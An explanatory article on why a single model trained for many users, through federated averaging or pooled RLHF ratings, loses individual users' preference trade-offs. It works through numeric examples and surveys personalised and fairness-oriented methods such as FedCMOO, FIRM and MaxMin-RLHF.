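# Why one model averaged over many users can ignore their stated trade-offs, and how personalised models try to respect them

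## Objectives, weights and models trained for many users

Multi-objective learning is machine learning for tasks where a model has to meet several objectives at once, and where doing better on one often means doing worse on another. For example, a drone may have to trade speed for battery life, and a chatbot may have to trade helpfulness for caution. Users disagree about the right balance, and some systems let them state it as a list of numbers. But when developers train one model across all users and give everyone the same copy, the model often learns a single compromise, and a user who changes the numbers sees little or no difference in its behaviour.

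Hartmann, Danoy and Bouvry (2025), in *FedPref*, illustrate the problem with submarines searching for treasure. Each crew weighs a short dive against a valuable haul, and the more valuable treasure lies deeper. A crew that cares mostly about distance should end up at the nearest chest, and one that cares mostly about treasure should reach the seabed. If the submarines share one model, they may all take the same middle course. Each crew's result may still score reasonably well by its own weights, but the weights "have essentially lost their expected meaning".

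### Objectives, weights and trade-offs

An objective is one quantity the model should do well on. Engineers track it with a loss, where lower is better, or with a reward, where higher is better. A user's preference weights are non-negative numbers, one per objective, that sum to 1 and say how much each objective matters to that user. The usual way to get a single score out of several objectives is the weighted sum, also known as linear scalarisation: multiply each objective by its weight and add. For a model with parameters θ (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and m objectives, the score is

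f(θ) = w₁f₁(θ) + w₂f₂(θ) + … + wₘfₘ(θ)

Suppose a submarine can make one of three dives, each scored out of ten for short distance and for treasure. The shallow dive scores 9 and 1, the middle dive 7 and 7, and the deep dive 1 and 9. For a user who puts a weight of 0.8 on distance and 0.2 on treasure, the shallow dive is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4, the middle dive 7.0 and the deep dive 2.6, so this user should get the shallow dive. If the weights are swapped, the deep dive is best, with 7.4. If both weights are 0.5, the middle dive is best, with 7 against 5 for each of the others.

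*Multi-objective methods in Federated Learning* (Hartmann, Danoy and Bouvry, 2025) says that one outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is better on at least one objective and no worse on the rest. None of these dives dominates another, but the middle dive would dominate a fourth dive with marks of 5 and 5, because both of its marks are higher. The outcomes that no other outcome dominates make up the Pareto front, where any gain on one objective means a loss on another.

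Weights pick a point on that front, but they can't always reach every point. If the middle dive earned only 4 and 4, it would still lie on the front, but no weights would select it, because it would always score 4 and one of the two extreme dives would always score at least 5. This limitation is well known. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) accept it because weighted sums are simple and people can read the weights.

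### How one model comes to serve many users

A shared model is one set of parameters that developers train across many users and give to all of them. Federated learning produces such models from data that cannot leave its owners, for reasons of privacy or bandwidth. Each participant, or client, trains on its own data and sends only the resulting model to a central server. The standard method is federated averaging (FedAvg), and one round of it goes like this:

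1. The server sends the current shared model θ to the clients taking part.
2. Each client k trains its copy on its own data. It repeatedly takes a small step that lowers its own loss Fₖ, so that θₖ becomes θₖ − η∇Fₖ(θₖ), where ∇Fₖ is the slope of the loss and η sets the size of the step.
3. Each client sends its changed copy θₖ back to the server. The data stays where it was.
4. The server averages the copies. A client with nₖ of the n training examples counts for a share nₖ/n, so the new shared model is θ = Σₖ (nₖ/n) θₖ.

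If one client has 100 examples and another has 300, and a parameter is 2.0 in the first client's copy and 4.0 in the second's, the new shared value is 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.75 × 4.0 = 3.5. When all clients hold equal amounts of data, as in the version that *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes, the server takes a plain mean.

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networs from Decentralized Data* (2016) gives the reasoning behind the averaging. If every client takes exactly one step before sending its copy back, averaging the copies gives the same result as one step down the average of all the clients' losses. Letting clients take many steps between rounds reduces communication, but the match is no longer exact. Where users have preference weights, the weights enter only in step 2, where each client's loss Fₖ is its own weighted sum. In Hartmann and colleagues' setting,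 the server never learns any user's weights.

Language models reach a shared compromise differently. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses that people have labelled. Human raters then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores responses. For a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, training increases log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where r is the score and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. This quantity grows as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from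 the model's earlier behaviour. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Model for All* that this procedure commits the model to a single average preference that its developers chose. Developers who want several objectives typically train one reward model for each and combine the scores in the same kind of weighted sum as before, as *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes.

### Different data and different weights

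Users of a shared model can differ in their data. For example, one drone may fly over open sea and another over a city, while both operators care most about saving energy. Users can also differ in their weights, as when both drones fly over the same city but one operator wants speed and the other wants battery life. According to Hartmann and colleagues, research on federated learning has dealt mostly with differences in data and hardware. They call differences in weights preference heterogeneity.

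Different weights are harder for a single model to handle than different data. A large enough model can often handle different data, because the camera picture shows whether there is sea or city below, and the model can learn a good response to each. When the weights differ, both drones can receive the same picture but should respond differently. A model whose only input is the picture can't satisfy both operators, however much data it is trained on. Developers must either fit a personalised model to each user's weights or use a preference-conditioned model, which receives the weights as an extra input. Real users will often differ in both data and weights, a case that Hartmann and colleagues leave to future work.

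### Testing whether the weights still matter

Controllability is how reliably a change in the stated weights produces the matching change in outcome. The obvious thing to measure is something else, the average weighted score: score each user's outcome by that user's own weights, then take the mean. Take three users of the submarine model. User A puts 0.8 on distance and 0.2 on treasure, user B puts 0.5 on each, and user C puts 0.2 on distance and 0.8 on treasure. If each gets the dive that suits them, they score 7.4, 7.0 and 7.4, an average of 7.27. If all three get the middle dive, the average is 7.00. So the shared model keeps 96 per cent of the best possible average while nobody has any control at all. Even user A, who wanted a short dive, is only 0.4 worse off than with the best model for those weights. (The name for this gap, when the objectives are losses, is excess loss.)

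Researchers therefore also look at the whole set of outcomes that users receive. The simplest check is to count the distinct trade-offs, meaning the different outcomes that no other outcome in the set dominates. Hypervolume is the size of the region of outcomes that the set matches or beats, measured from a fixed reference point. With zero marks as the reference point, the middle dive alone covers an area of 7 × 7 = 49, and adding the two extreme dives raises it only to 53. Inverted generational distance is the average distance from each point on the best known front to the nearest outcome that some user received. It is 0 if the users' outcomes cover the front, and 4.2 if every user gets the middle dive.

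None of these three measures depends on who received what. If user A gets the deep dive and user C gets the shallow one, the count, the hypervolume and the distance remain perfect, although both users got the opposite of what they asked for. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, can detect this. It compares users in pairs, and a pair is in the right order if the user with more weight on treasure also got more treasure. Tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, so it runs from 1 (always the right order) to −1 (always reversed).

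Four hypothetical systems show how the measures can give different results. In the fourth, the three users receive scores of (7.0, 6.8), (6.9, 6.9) and (6.8, 7.0) on the two objectives, so the scores follow the users' weights but differ by at most 0.2 between users.

| System | Average weighted score | Distinct trade-offs | Hypervolume | Distance to best known front | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
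| Each user gets the matching dive | 7.27 | 3 | 53 | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone gets the middle dive | 7.00 | 1 | 49 | 4.2 | undefined |
| A and C get each other's dives | 4.07 | 3 | 53 | 0 | −1 |
| Outcomes barely move | 6.94 | 3 | 49 | 4.1 | 1 |

Tau has no useful value in the second row because every outcome is the same, which leaves no order to compare. De las Heras Molins and colleagues make the same point about systems that ignore the weights, and instead check how little those systems' outcomes vary.

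Experiments also show that a model can score well on average without giving users real control over trade-offs. Hartmann and colleagues ran twenty clients with fairly similar weights on Deterministic Minecart, a simulated mining task with three objectives. Federated averaging, which trains one shared model, had the best average weighted score of the ten methods they compared, at −2.47, against −3.61 for clients who trained alone (closer to zero is better). Yet the shared model gave all twenty clients the same trade-off, while separate training found 3.2 trade-offs on average. Separate training also did better on hypervolume (201 against 92) and on distance to the best known front (0.39 against 8.23). The shared model's lead in average score is uncertain, since its standard deviation was 3.3, but its count of one trade-off did not vary.

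A user who scores higher by their own weights seems to have lost nothing if those weights never change and the user trusts the weighted sum completely. Hartmann and colleagues argue, however, that one solution for everybody defeats the purpose even when it scores well, because people model a task with several objectives in order to get different trade-offs. Their argument is strongest for a user who changes the weights later and finds that nothing happens.

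The other measures can also mislead. Sparsity, a common one, reflects the distance between neighbouring trade-offs, and researchers usually prefer it low. With only one trade-off it is zero by definition, so a model that offers no control gets a perfect score. Another measure counts the distinct trade-offs found. On a simulated moon-landing task with widely spread weights, clients with a single shared model appeared to find 9.3, the same number as clients who trained alone. Hartmann and colleagues attribute such counts mainly to random variation between test runs.

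Hypervolume can even rank an agent that ignores the weights above one that responds to them. De las Heras Molins and colleagues trained game-playing agents, one of which received the weights as input while two others ignored them. In a team battle game, an ordinary agent that never saw the weights reached a hypervolume of 1.33, while the agent that responded to them reached 0.37, because the ordinary agent played better. The researchers recommend computing a rank correlation for each objective separately, and their results for the game Snake show why. The correlation between weight and outcome was 0.96 for one objective and −0.66 for another, so putting more weight on the second objective produced less of it. They used Spearman's coefficient, which is related to Kendall's tau but also accounts for how far apart the ranks are. Using tau assumes only that more weight should bring more of the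 objective.

Language models show a similar split between quality and control. *MATO* (2026) reports a test in which researchers lowered the weight on helpfulness, as opposed to humour, from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2. Methods that put all of a user's preferences into one prompt earned high rewards overall, but their outcomes were poorly spread along the front.

A high tau is not conclusive either, as the last row of the table suggests. He and colleagues tested several ways of trading humour against helpfulness. Their own method and one that blends separately trained models both reached a tau of 1.00, but the average distance between trade-offs was 1.44 for the first and 1.01 for the second. A third method also scored 1.00, but on only five settings of the weights. Chance alone gives a perfect or perfectly reversed order about one time in sixty with five settings, compared with about one in twenty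 million with the eleven settings used for the other two methods.

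## How averaging removes a user's weights

A shared model gives every user the same trade-off largely because of simple arithmetic. Suppose n users share the same m objectives f₁, …, fₘ and differ only in their weights. User i puts weight wᵢⱼ on objective j, so this user's loss is Fᵢ(θ) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ fⱼ(θ). Training one model for everybody means minimising the average of these losses, and because each loss is a sum, the terms can be regrouped by objective:

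(1/n) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ fⱼ(θ) = Σⱼ w̄ⱼ fⱼ(θ), where w̄ⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢⱼ

Averaging the users' weighted sums therefore gives the same result as a single weighted sum that uses their average weights. With two objectives, the target is the same whether every user puts 0.5 on each, or half the users put all their weight on the first and the other half put all of theirs on the second.

If one of n users raises their weight on an objective by d, the average weight rises by d/n. With 1,000 users, raising one user's weight from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the average by 0.0006. If the server averages clients in proportion to their data, as federated averaging often does, the increase is d times the user's share of the data. In either case, the change affects the model only after a new round of training, so users can't adjust a finished model by changing their stated weights.

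The regrouping works only if the users' objectives are the same. If users' data differ as well as their weights, each user has their own version of every objective, and the weights also affect whose data count most. For example, a drone operator who puts 0.9 on speed has a large influence on how the shared model learns to fly fast, but all the operators still get the same model.

### What each user loses

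Take a model with a single parameter x and two losses, x² and (x − 1)². The first is lowest at 0 and the second at 1, and every x from 0 to 1 lies on the Pareto front. A user who puts weight w on the first loss has a total loss of

w x² + (1 − w)(x − 1)² = (x − (1 − w))² + w(1 − w)

The squared term is the user's excess loss, which is zero at the user's best x, 1 − w. The remaining w(1 − w) is unavoidable because the two objectives conflict. With average weight w̄, the shared model sits at x = 1 − w̄, where a user's excess loss is (w − w̄)².

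Three users with weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have an average weight of 0.5, so all three get x = 0.5:

| Weight on x² | Own best x | Loss at own best x | Loss at shared x = 0.5 | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The first and third users could each have had a loss of 0.09 with a model trained for their own weights. The shared model gives all three users a loss of 0.25, which makes it seem to treat them equally. The first and third users can't discover the difference by trying other weights on the shared model, because both losses are 0.25 at x = 0.5, and so is any weighted average of them. They would need to know what loss a model trained for their own weights could achieve.

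The average excess loss is 0.32/3, or about 0.107, which is the variance of the three weights. This holds for any group of users in this example, because the average of (w − w̄)² is the definition of variance. The average excess loss is zero if all users have the same weight, and largest (0.25) if half have a weight of 0 and half have a weight of 1. These figures assume that each user could find their own best x exactly, which is harder with little data.

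### What changes with many local steps

Federated averaging follows the average-weights result exactly when every client counts equally and takes one local step per round. With more local steps, each client's model moves part of the way towards that client's own best model before the server averages them all.

Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2024) bounded this effect for smooth, bowl-shaped losses in *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*. When clients compute exact gradients, training settles at a point whose distance from the minimum of the average loss is at most proportional to η(H − 1), where H is the number of local steps. The gap disappears at H = 1. For small steps, the gap also depends on whether the clients' losses curve differently. In the example above, both losses have the same curvature, so the shared model ends up at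 x = 0.5 however many local steps the clients take.

The result changes if the second loss is steeper, say 4(x − 1)². The three users' best values of x are then about 0.31, 0.80 and 0.97, and the best x for the average weights is 0.80. *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (2024) gives a formula for where training settles with losses of this kind. With one local step, it settles at 0.80. With very many steps of a fixed size, it approaches the average of the users' own best values, which is 0.69. Local steps can change the compromise, but all users still get the same one. They also don't give a single user much more influence, since even with very many steps each of the n users' best values counts for 1/n of the result.

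Neural networks have more complicated losses, so these formulas are only a rough guide to them. The server still sends out one average, though.

### When there is no usable middle

In the quadratic example, the shared model lands between the users, but in some tasks it goes to one extreme. Suppose a model can choose among three options with rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). A user with weight w on the first objective scores them at w, 1 − w and 0.4. One of the first two scores is always at least 0.5, so the third option never scores highest, even with the average weights. The same was true of the submarine's middle dive when it earned only 4 and 4. Everyone gets the first option if the average weight on the first objective is above 0.5, and the second if it is below 0.5.

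With user weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is 0.533 and everyone gets the first option. The third user scores 0.2, although the second option would have given them 0.8. If this user lowers their weight to 0.15, the average is still above 0.5 and everyone still gets the first option. If they lower it to 0.05, the average falls to 0.483 and everyone gets the second option, which cuts the first user's score from 0.9 to 0.1. So changing one user's weight usually has no effect here, but it can occasionally change the outcome for everybody.

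The third option would have given every user 0.4, twice what the worst-off user gets from the first. A model that chose between the first two options by a coin toss would average 0.5 on both objectives, but each decision would still be one of the two extremes.

*ParetoChat* (2026) calls outcomes like the third option "unsupported". A graph of two objectives shows why no weights select them. All outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the best outcome is the last achievable one the line touches as it slides in the direction of improvement. If the front has a dent, that last outcome is always on one side of the dent or the other. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, shows that when the whole front curves inwards, only its two ends can be selected.

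*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) reports the same outcome in a numerical test. The front included a balanced compromise with a value of about 0.562 on each objective, but the weighted sum returned only the two ends of the front, whatever the weights. Other ways of combining the objectives reached the middle.

Averaging can cause problems even when the front is straight, as in an example from *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) where the two losses are t and 1 − t. Any weight other than exactly 0.5 selects an end of the front, and at 0.5 all the points tie. The average weight of a large group will rarely be exactly 0.5, so a shared model would almost always end up at one extreme, even if most users wanted something in between.

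### Methods that keep the objectives separate

Since the weights disappear when the server adds up the clients' weighted sums, an obvious alternative is to keep the objectives apart during training. Several federated methods do this, and most of them build on the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012. At each step, MGDA computes the gradient gⱼ of every objective's loss and then solves

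minimise ‖λ₁g₁ + … + λₘgₘ‖² over λ, with every λⱼ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₘ = 1

The model then takes a step against this combined gradient. Askin, Sharma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* that, for small steps, this direction makes the smallest improvement among the objectives as large as possible. The algorithm calculates the numbers λ from the gradients rather than taking them from users, even though they look like preference weights.

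If the shortest combined gradient has length zero, no direction improves all the objectives at once. The model is then Pareto stationary, and MGDA stops. When the losses are smooth, every point on the Pareto front is Pareto stationary, so reaching such a point does not indicate which trade-off the model has learned.

In the quadratic example, the gradients of x² and (x − 1)² are 2x and 2(x − 1). Between 0 and 1 they have opposite signs, so some mixture of them cancels out, and every x from 0 to 1 is Pareto stationary. With small steps, training that starts at −1 ends at 0, training that starts at 2 ends at 1, and training that starts at 0.3 never moves, so the starting point alone determines the trade-off. In their survey of the field, Hartmann and colleagues say that such methods converge quickly but that their main disadvantage is the lack of control over which solution they find.

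The survey also describes FedMGDA+, a 2022 algorithm that treats each client's loss as a separate objective. If each client's loss is its own weighted sum, the weights do affect the result, but only slightly. The three users in the example have their best points at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so training can stop anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. If it starts at 0, it stops at about 0.1, which is best for the first user but gives the third an excess loss of 0.64. The method guarantees that no client gets worse in an averaging step, which is much weaker than guaranteeing each client the trade-off it asked for.

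Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Multi-Objective Learning*, brought MGDA to clients that have several objectives each. One round of their method goes as follows:

1. Each client makes a copy of the shared model for every objective it cares about, and trains each copy on that objective alone.
2. The client sends the server one update per objective.
3. For each objective, the server averages the updates from the clients that care about it.
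4. The server solves the MGDA problem for λ and moves the shared model in the resulting direction.

In Yang and colleagues' framework, a client can only mark each objective as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). They say the framework allows for distinct preferences, such as shoppers who care about different combinations of price, brand and delivery speed. But a user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a user with 0.1 and 0.9 would both enter two 1s, so the server couldn't tell them apart. All clients also receive the same final model.

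The experiments mainly measured training speed. On images that combine two handwritten digits, for example, taking 20 local steps instead of one cut the number of communication rounds needed to learn one of the digits from 82 to 5. This speedup is unrelated to whether users can choose a trade-off.

Yang and colleagues proved that when this kind of training uses randomly sampled data, their measure of distance from Pareto stationarity shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/2) over T rounds. *A Momentum-Based Variance-Reduced Algorithm for Federated Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) later improved the rate to T^(−2/3). Both results guarantee only that training approaches some Pareto-stationary point.

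Rao, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *Federated Multi-Objective Learning with Controlled Pareto Frontiers* that neither MGDA nor Yang and colleagues' method lets anyone specify a trade-off between objectives. Their method is meant to make the shared model fairer to clients with unusual data. It keeps training within a region centred on equal treatment and uses each client's measured losses as an "implicit preference" instead of weights the client states. The evidence for it is weak, because the paper gives the worst-served client's accuracy gain as "up to X%", with no number filled in.

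### One preference for the whole federation

Some of these methods accept a stated preference, but it must be the same for all clients. Askin and colleagues' FedCMOO began as a way to reduce the communication required by Yang and colleagues' method, which needs a separate upload for every objective. In FedCMOO, clients send compressed gradients, which the server uses to calculate the objectives' weights, λ. Every client then trains on the same weighted sum and returns a single update. If the server never changes λ, the method is federated averaging with fixed weights.

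Letting λ change helps when the objectives' losses are on different scales. Askin and colleagues trained a model to read two digits in one image, with a different type of loss for each digit. Minimising the plain average of the losses gave accuracies of 10.5 and 93.4 per cent, so the model had learned almost nothing about the first digit. FedCMOO reached 95.0 and 70.3 per cent, a more balanced compromise, but all users still share it.

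A variant called FedCMOO-Pref takes a preference vector r and trains the model towards r₁F₁ = r₂F₂ = … = rₘFₘ, where Fⱼ is the loss on objective j. Unlike the weights in a weighted sum, the entries of r set the ratios between the final losses. In the quadratic example, r = (4, 1) requires 4x² = (x − 1)², which gives x = 1/3. Weights in the same proportion, 0.8 and 0.2, would give x = 0.2.

Askin and colleagues trained models with different settings of r, and the losses mostly changed to match. The models did not fully meet very uneven preferences, and when one objective was much easier than the other, the easier objective's loss stayed lower than requested. Whoever runs the federation can therefore steer the model to some extent, but the clients can't steer it separately because they all share one r and one model.

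Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues (2026), in *FIRM*, a paper that first appeared in November 2025, apply similar ideas to language models. Each client has one reward model per objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. The client works out a gradient for each objective and combines them itself, so it has to send only one update. To find λ, it solves

minimise ‖λ₁g₁ + … + λₘgₘ‖² + β(λ₁² + … + λₘ²)

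under the same conditions as in MGDA. The second term is there because λ can be very sensitive to noise. Suppose two gradients have squared lengths of 1.0 and 1.1 and an inner product of 1.0. Without the second term, the client puts all its weight on the first objective. If chance differences in the sampled responses swap the two lengths on another client, that client puts all its weight on the second. With β = 0.05, the weights on the first objective are 0.75 and 0.25, so the two clients disagree less. FIRM is thus designed to make the clients' λ more alike.

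To add a preference vector p, Nourzad and colleagues replace the second term with λ₁²/p₁ + … + λₘ²/pₘ. A larger pⱼ reduces the penalty for putting weight on objective j, and the term alone is smallest when λ is proportional to p. With one client and exact gradients, λ must also be proportional to p when training ends. The model stops moving only when the combined gradient is zero. The first term is then as small as it can be, so λ must minimise the second term as well. The model therefore stops under the same condition as it would with an ordinary weighted sum with weights p.

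In the quadratic example, p = (0.8, 0.2) therefore leads to x = 0.2, and the original version with β leads to x = 0.5, the equal compromise. However, the combined gradient towards these points can be small. With β = 0.01, the value in most of the experiments, it is only about 0.002 in size at x = 0.3, while the separate gradients are 0.6 and −1.4, so a short training run could end well away from the intended trade-off.

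FIRM trained a shared model well. In a test with three objectives, it raised helpfulness from 0.48 to 0.65, harmlessness from 0.09 to 0.13 and conciseness from 0.85 to 0.99. A version of FedCMOO without compression ended at 0.50, 0.11 and 0.93. In a separate run with two clients and a larger, 8-billion-parameter model, FIRM raised helpfulness from 0.48 to 0.70 and harmlessness from 0.08 to 0.11.

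Setting a higher preference for an objective also led to a higher reward for it, as intended. This could change the model's answers in serious ways. When asked whether it is all right to shoot someone who is breaking in, the model trained mainly for harmlessness answered no and suggested calling the police, while the one trained mainly for helpfulness first answered yes and then added warnings.

But each setting of p required its own training run, and each run produced one model for all the clients. Nourzad and colleagues divided the data unevenly among clients, and in another experiment they gave half the clients a different reward model for helpfulness, which left λ almost unchanged. They did not test clients with different preference vectors. Such clients would all receive the same model, because the server averages their updates. Nourzad and colleagues leave personalised models to future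 work.

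## When preferences are pooled through ratings

Language models can lose individual trade-offs even when nobody averages their parameters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the problem starts in the reward model used for training. Its input doesn't identify the rater, so when two raters disagree about the same pair of responses, one set of scores has to fit both choices.

Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

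P(y₁ over y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a fuller answer and 40 per cent prefer a more cautious one. The best-fitting model gives the fuller answer a 0.6 probability of being preferred, so that answer's score must be ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 higher. The gap would be the same if every rater were torn and picked the fuller answer six times out of ten. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes the pooled preference as an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the ratings. This average hides individual differences, much as averaging model weights in federated learning hides differences between users' models.

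With three or more responses, the scores may not even fit the pooled choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that a formula can describe every individual's choices and still fail for the population. Suppose half the raters prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.9, and so, by the formula, A to C with probability 0.99, while the other half choose at random. In the pooled data, A beats B and B beats C 70 per cent of the time. The formula then predicts that A beats C 84 per cent of the time, but the actual figure is 74 per cent.

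### How a 60 per cent majority gets 98 per cent of the answers

The reward model at least records that the vote was close, but reinforcement learning can discard most of that information. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best solution is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is a response's probability before training, π is its probability afterwards and β is the penalty coefficient. A gap of 0.405 multiplies the odds of the fuller answer by exp(0.405/β). With β = 0.1 this is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so a model that started out giving both answers equally often gives the fuller one about 98 per cent of the time. The 40 per cent of raters who wanted caution would get it about one time in sixty.

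Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that, with no penalty, a model would always give the answer preferred by a majority of 51 to 49. A stronger penalty preserves more of the starting model's habits. With β = 1, a model that initially gives the fuller answer half the time ends up giving it 60 per cent of the time, but one that starts at 10 per cent reaches only 14 per cent. Starting models are often far from evenly split. When Xiao and colleagues generated random pairs of responses with Llama-2-7B, a small language model from Meta, it often gave one response nearly all of the probability. The bias remains even if the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly.

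Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the model's output should match the raters' preferences in proportion. On Llama-2-7B this cut their measure of mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57. Even with a perfect match, though, every user would get the fuller answer 60 per cent of the time and the cautious one 40 per cent, whichever they wanted.

### Ranking by Borda count

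Each comparison shows which response a rater prefers but not by how much. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when raters differ in ways the reward model's inputs don't include, the model ranks responses by Borda count. This voting rule ranks options by the average share of comparisons each one wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score.

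This rule can reject a good compromise. For example, suppose three responses have these marks out of ten for helpfulness and caution: a full answer (9, 1), a balanced one (7, 7) and a cautious one (1, 9). Sixty per cent of raters put a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, and the other 40 per cent put 0.2 on it. Each rater picks the response with the higher weighted sum.

| Response | Score for the 60 per cent | Score for the 40 per cent | Average score | Comparisons won |
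|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 7.4 | 2.6 | 5.48 | 60% |
| Balanced | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.00 | 50% |
| Cautious | 2.6 | 7.4 | 4.52 | 40% |

Pooling the raters' comparisons selects the full answer, even though averaging their weights would select the balanced one. Each rater's choice counts the same however strong the preference, so the majority's slight preference for the full answer (7.4 against 7.0) outweighs the minority's strong preference for the balanced one (7.0 against 2.6).

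The ranking also depends on which other responses are in the pool. Suppose developers add a fourth response, marked (6.9, 6.9), which every rater likes slightly less than the balanced answer. The balanced answer now wins 67 per cent of its comparisons and overtakes the full answer, which still wins 60 per cent. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer the fourth response to the balanced one, the full answer would return to first place. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that Borda count can give raters this kind of incentive to misreport.

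They also show that pooling is harmless if raters' disagreements amount to random noise that is independent and equally spread for every response. In that case, the reward model ranks responses by their average score. Differences in weights don't produce this kind of noise. In the table, all raters give the balanced answer the same score but disagree sharply about the other two.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most raters would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps the majority a little but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

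Other training methods can reduce such losses but can't eliminate them. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that raters choose more consistently when they care more, so comparisons carry some information about the strength of their preferences. Even then, if each rater makes only one comparison, no method can always find the response with the best average value. Suppose raters choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99 per cent of the time. The paper's bound implies that every method will in some cases achieve only about 39 per cent of the best possible average. Standard RLHF can do far worse when the penalty keeps the model close to its starting model. Nash learning from human feedback has the best guarantee, though it still produces one model for everybody. It looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix beats in a majority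 of comparisons.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a single reward model can't serve a group with distinctive preferences as well as that group's own reward model would. The shortfall, measured by the group's own reward, is at least a positive constant times ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the ratings and ε measures how unusual its preferences are. With two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences, which is the same for both, so if the ratings split 80 to 20, the bound is four times as high for the minority.

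The proof assumes unlimited data, Bradley–Terry preferences and rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. It also assumes that one reward model can reproduce the pooled preferences exactly, but the example with A, B and C shows that this is not always possible. The last step of the algebra also mistakenly leaves ε(1 − η) unsquared, which makes the published bound too large. The basic conclusion still holds, because a group whose preferences differ from the pooled ones also has a different best model.

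Chakraborty and colleagues tested the effect by having GPT-4 play two groups of raters. One group wanted answers a primary-school pupil could understand, and the other wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67 per cent of one group's choices and 70 per cent of the other's. When one group was ten times larger, the figures were 72 per cent for the majority and 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

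Their remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, makes the worst-off group's reward as high as possible:

1. Start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on its own raters' comparisons, then reassign the raters, and repeat until the groups settle.
3. Find the group that currently gets the lowest average reward from the language model.
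4. Train the language model for one step on that group's reward, then return to step 3.

In the table above, the full and cautious answers each leave one group with 2.6, while the balanced answer gives both groups 7.0. MaxMin-RLHF would therefore choose the balanced answer, however small the minority. In the test with simple and expert answers, which used only 50 prompts, it beat the untrained model in 57.5 per cent of comparisons by the first group's standard and 60 per cent by the second's. A model trained with a single reward on the ten-to-one data won 55 and 45 per cent. In a smaller and easier experiment with film reviews, 80 per cent of the raters wanted positive reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones, two wishes that hardly conflict. Single-reward training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

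The result is a fairer compromise, but every user still gets the same one and can't adjust it.

MaxMin-RLHF also has to compare scores between groups, but Bradley–Terry fitting doesn't put those scores on a common scale. If all the minority's scores in the table rose by 5, the predictions about its choices would stay the same. But the full answer would then score 7.4 for the majority and 7.6 for the minority, and MaxMin-RLHF would choose it over the balanced answer.

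Rules that protect the lowest score can also be easy to manipulate. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which raters divide 100 per cent between two answers. One rater reports 60 and 40, and all the others report 20 and 80. A rule that takes the lowest figure for each answer and rescales the results gives 33 and 67. If the lone rater exaggerates and reports 87 and 13, the outcome becomes 60 and 40, the split that rater wanted. The paper proposes charging raters for the effect their reports have on others.

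### A separate reward for each rater

Park and colleagues also describe ways to keep raters' rewards apart. In one, rater i's reward for a response y is

rᵢ(y) = θᵢ₁ψ₁(y) + … + θᵢₖψₖ(y)

All raters share the features ψ₁, …, ψₖ, and everyone's comparisons help train them. The numbers θᵢ₁, …, θᵢₖ are specific to rater i and are learned only from that rater's comparisons. With 1,000 raters, 4,096 raw inputs and k = 8, separate linear reward models would need about 4.1 million numbers, whereas the shared version needs about 41,000. For a new user, the model can keep the existing features and learn only eight numbers.

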